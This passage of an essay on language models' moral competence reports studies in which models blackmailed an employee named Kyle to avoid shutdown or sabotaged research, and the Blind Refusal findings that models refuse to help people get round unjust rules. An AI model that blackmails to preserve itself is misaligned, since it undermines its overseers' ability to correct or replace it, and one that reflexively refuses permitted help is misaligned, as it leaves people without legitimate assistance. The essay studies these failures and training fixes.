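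To apply Dishaw's standard, the hospital needs evidence of whether a particular fact affected a particular decision. Researchers could look for it by running the robot on two versions of a case, one with a lucid patient and one with a confused patient. They would then copy the activity that represents the patient's state of mind from the confused run into the lucid one. If the robot then decided to wake the brother, and copying the activity for the colour of the pyjamas made no difference, its verdict would depend on the patient's state of mind, as it should. This kind of experiment requires access to the inside of the network, which a robot's maker has but a hospital usually doesn't.

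### From judging to acting

Most of the research on language models concerns analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, rather than practical competence, the disposition to act on them. Lazar admits that this is true of his own laboratory's work, and that such work may not lead to better behaviour. He observes that people who want to become more ethical don't usually think a doctorate in moral philosophy is the most direct way.

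*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious failure of practical competence. The year before, Anthropic had placed models from several companies in fictional situations where they could do harm to reach a goal. In one, an AI agent with the goal of serving American interests learns from company emails that an employee named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him, often after writing that using the affair might count as blackmail but that a shutdown would prevent them from pursuing their goal.

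If that reasoning led to the blackmail, these models resemble Dishaw's hedge fund manager. They could identify the wrong but didn't treat it as a decisive reason against acting. They may have done slightly better than he did, since they seem to have given it some weight before setting it aside.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the failure in Anthropic's own models to a gap in their safety training. For the Claude 4 models, that training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools, so the models had learned how to talk to people about wrongdoing but not what to do with access to somebody's inbox. Dishaw gives a similar example in a human. Xavier, a photojournalist, understands why it is usually wrong to cause other people anxiety, but when he decides whether to tell his family about a dangerous trip, he gives no weight to the fact that they will be sick with worry.

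### Helping people get round bad rules

A system can also fail in the opposite direction, by being too cautious to act on what it recognises. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, give the full results of the study in which GPT models refused to help people get round rules, almost regardless of whether the rules deserved respect. They had a language model write 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. In the control group, the rule was fair and a good assistant should refuse. In the others, the body that imposed the rule had no right to, the rule was indefensible, someone was applying it unfairly, or the person had a compelling reason for an exception. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable, politically moderate reader wouldn't immediately agree that there was an injustice.

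The researchers tested the requests on 18 model versions from seven families. GPT-5.4 classified the answers without information about which model had written them, and its classifications closely matched human reviewers' judgements of whether an answer helped. On average, the models gave usable help in 24.6% of answers about bad rules and 4.2% of answers about good ones. The other 75.4% of answers about bad rules count as refusals, although they include sympathetic replies that suggested making a complaint or seeing a lawyer.

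The models differed widely. The five versions of GPT-5.4 helped people evade between 7.7% and 10.8% of the bad rules. Reasoning first made almost no difference to the full model, which helped with 9.7% when it reasoned and 9.9% when it didn't. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the bad rules but also with 33.5% of the good ones. That gap of 24.5 percentage points is slightly wider than the average of about 20, but Pattison and colleagues describe Grok 4 as more permissive, not more discriminating. Claude and Gemini did best, though no model both helped with most of the bad rules and refused to help with the good ones.

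Danger explains only some of the refusals. A filter flagged 57.4% of the requests about bad rules as calling for knowledge that other people could use to do harm, such as knowledge of security systems. The models refused 59.6% of the remaining requests, which implies that they refused about 87% of the flagged ones.

In 57.5% of their answers about bad rules, the models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience, but this made surprisingly little difference to whether they helped. The published figures imply that they helped about 26% of the time when they discussed the question and about 23% when they didn't. These are averages over very different models, and the classifier too often counted a passing remark as discussion. Even so, Pattison and colleagues have good grounds for saying that the models' reasoning about rules is poorly connected to what they do.

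They also say that the models often recognise that a rule is questionable and refuse anyway. Their measure doesn't quite establish this, because it counts a model as discussing the question whether it decides for the rule or against it. Suppose a hospital bars visitors after eight in the evening, and a woman whose father is dying arrives at twenty past. The front desk has turned her away, and she asks the robot how to reach his room without passing it. The robot observes that the rule exists to let patients sleep, that her father has a room to himself, and that he may not live until morning. Then it declines to help. On Dishaw's account, there are at least three ways to interpret this:

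- The robot never treats the pointlessness of the rule as a reason to help her. It resembles the hedge fund manager and lacks normative understanding.
- The robot concludes that it should help her, but a habit from its training produces a refusal. It resembles the other manager, who knew what he should do and couldn't resist the money, so the fault isn't in its understanding.
- The robot counts her father's condition in her favour and decides that other reasons outweigh it, perhaps because it can't check her story. It may be wrong, but it resembles Anna, the journalist who weighed real considerations and reached the wrong conclusion.

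Researchers could begin to separate these by asking a model, in a different conversation, what an assistant in its position ought to do. If the model says the assistant should help but refuses when the woman asks, it has either the manager's weakness of will or two sets of standards. Lazar thinks the refusals are a side effect of training, because teaching a model to obey the rules that apply to it also makes it enforce other people's rules on its users.

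### Teaching reasons as well as verdicts

If training produces these gaps, different training might close them. Developers have long disagreed about how much a model needs to be told. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic used an AI system instead of human raters to judge a model's answers by written principles. They compared a list of principles targeting particular faults, such as expressing a desire for power, with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". With the single principle alone, the largest models learned to avoid many of these faults, although the detailed list gave the researchers finer control over particular harms.

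Those principles mostly stated what a model should prefer. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic published in January and uses in training, also explains why. It generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, keeps firm rules for a few especially dangerous matters, and tries to explain those rules. In most cases, Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out the rules itself. The document even gives reasons for its most restrictive demand, that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Present models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it, so people need to be able to correct them. Nolan (2026) reported the change in *Fortune*, where an Anthropic spokesperson said that models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways.

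A company can publish reasons without its model learning anything from them. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues are better evidence, because they compare training on good behaviour alone with training on good behaviour and the reasons for it. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

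| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same material | About 1% |
| A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
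| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite to bring it into line with the constitution | 19% |

The examples of good behaviour helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasoning helped much more. To produce this reasoning, the researchers gave the AI in the examples extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, then deleted those instructions before training.

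In the advice conversations, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model faces the dilemma and has to act. The set of advice conversations was about 28 times smaller than the largest set of examples and worked just as well. It also gave the best overall result on a broader assessment of misconduct, while the examples that resembled the tests did little to improve behaviour outside them. In this model, at least, improving the advice it gave other people improved its own conduct. That supports Lazar's hope that analytical competence can lead to practical competence.

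The comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of reasons from that of verdicts. The instructions that produced the reasoning may have improved the examples in other ways, such as by having the AI raise its concerns openly instead of ignoring the temptation. The final rewrite, which made a large difference to the advice, changed whole answers, not only their reasons. The model may also have learned to imitate an admirable character. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on a large collection of documents about the constitution and stories in which an AI behaves well cut the rate of blackmail in another test from 65% to 19%. The stories narrated the character's thinking, but the researchers aren't sure whether this was necessary or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked.

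On Dishaw's account, it matters whether the model now counts coercion as a reason against an action when it decides what to do, but not much whether it acquired its dispositions from arguments or stories. After training on the advice, the model did treat blackmail this way in its explanations. In one, it considered threatening Kyle, rejected this because it would be manipulative and would violate his privacy, and accepted the shutdown. Its conduct also changed, and the two changes together are better evidence than either would be alone. Nothing in Dishaw's account guaranteed that practice in explaining would improve the model's behaviour.

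The tests were few and fictional, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. *Blind Refusal* doesn't settle whether the constitution is the reason for Claude's better judgement about rules, because Gemini also did well, although its training, as far as Lazar can tell, puts less emphasis on this kind of competence.

### Whether trained values are the robot's own

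Someone could accept all these results and still deny that the robot has reasons of its own. The kindness in a letter of condolence belongs to the person who wrote it. Likewise, the objection goes, a robot that keeps a patient's secret is only carrying out the values of the company that trained it.

One reply to the objection that a robot's values really belong to its designers is that people don't choose their first values either. A nurse may be kind because her parents were kind and scolded her when she wasn't, but we don't say her kindness is really theirs. She does more than pass on a message, as a letter does, because she applies what she learned to patients her parents never imagined. The same is true of a robot that sensibly weighs a new patient's wishes.

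But some ways of acquiring values are unlike an upbringing. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two professors. Ann is devoted to her work because of choices she has made over many years. Beth used to care about other things, until her dean had her brainwashed overnight to make her exactly like Ann. They now have the same values, but Beth's don't seem to be her own, because the brainwashing replaced what she cared about and gave her no chance to consider whether she agreed.

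A language model is like Beth in that its developers change its values by adjusting the numbers in its network, and it can't refuse. Even training it on reasons isn't the same as persuading someone, since the procedure would adjust the network just as readily towards bad reasons. But the model is more like a small child in that a newly pretrained network probably has no settled values for the training to replace. Parents also shape their children long before the children can assess what they hear. On a plausible view, a person's values are her own because she can later examine them, give some up and keep others for reasons she accepts. The hospital can ask the same of a robot. It should be able to abandon a trained habit when someone gives it a good reason, without also abandoning good habits for bad reasons.

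A more worrying version of the objection is that the values don't go very deep. Pattison and colleagues mention the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current training produces only "shallow behavioral dispositions" and no real capacity to deliberate about conflicting norms. The advice experiment counts against this to some extent, because the training had effects in situations quite unlike the training itself. The models with the best recall of the constitution also tended to resort to blackmail least, which is further evidence against it, although more training might simply have improved both recall and behaviour.

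Other findings by Kutasov and colleagues support Millière. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked "what do you think". The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's later models. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. An agent's values would seem less its own if it acted on them only under a particular name. Robot makers often build on another company's model and give the robot a new name and instructions, so the hospital should test the robot under the name and instructions it will have on the ward.
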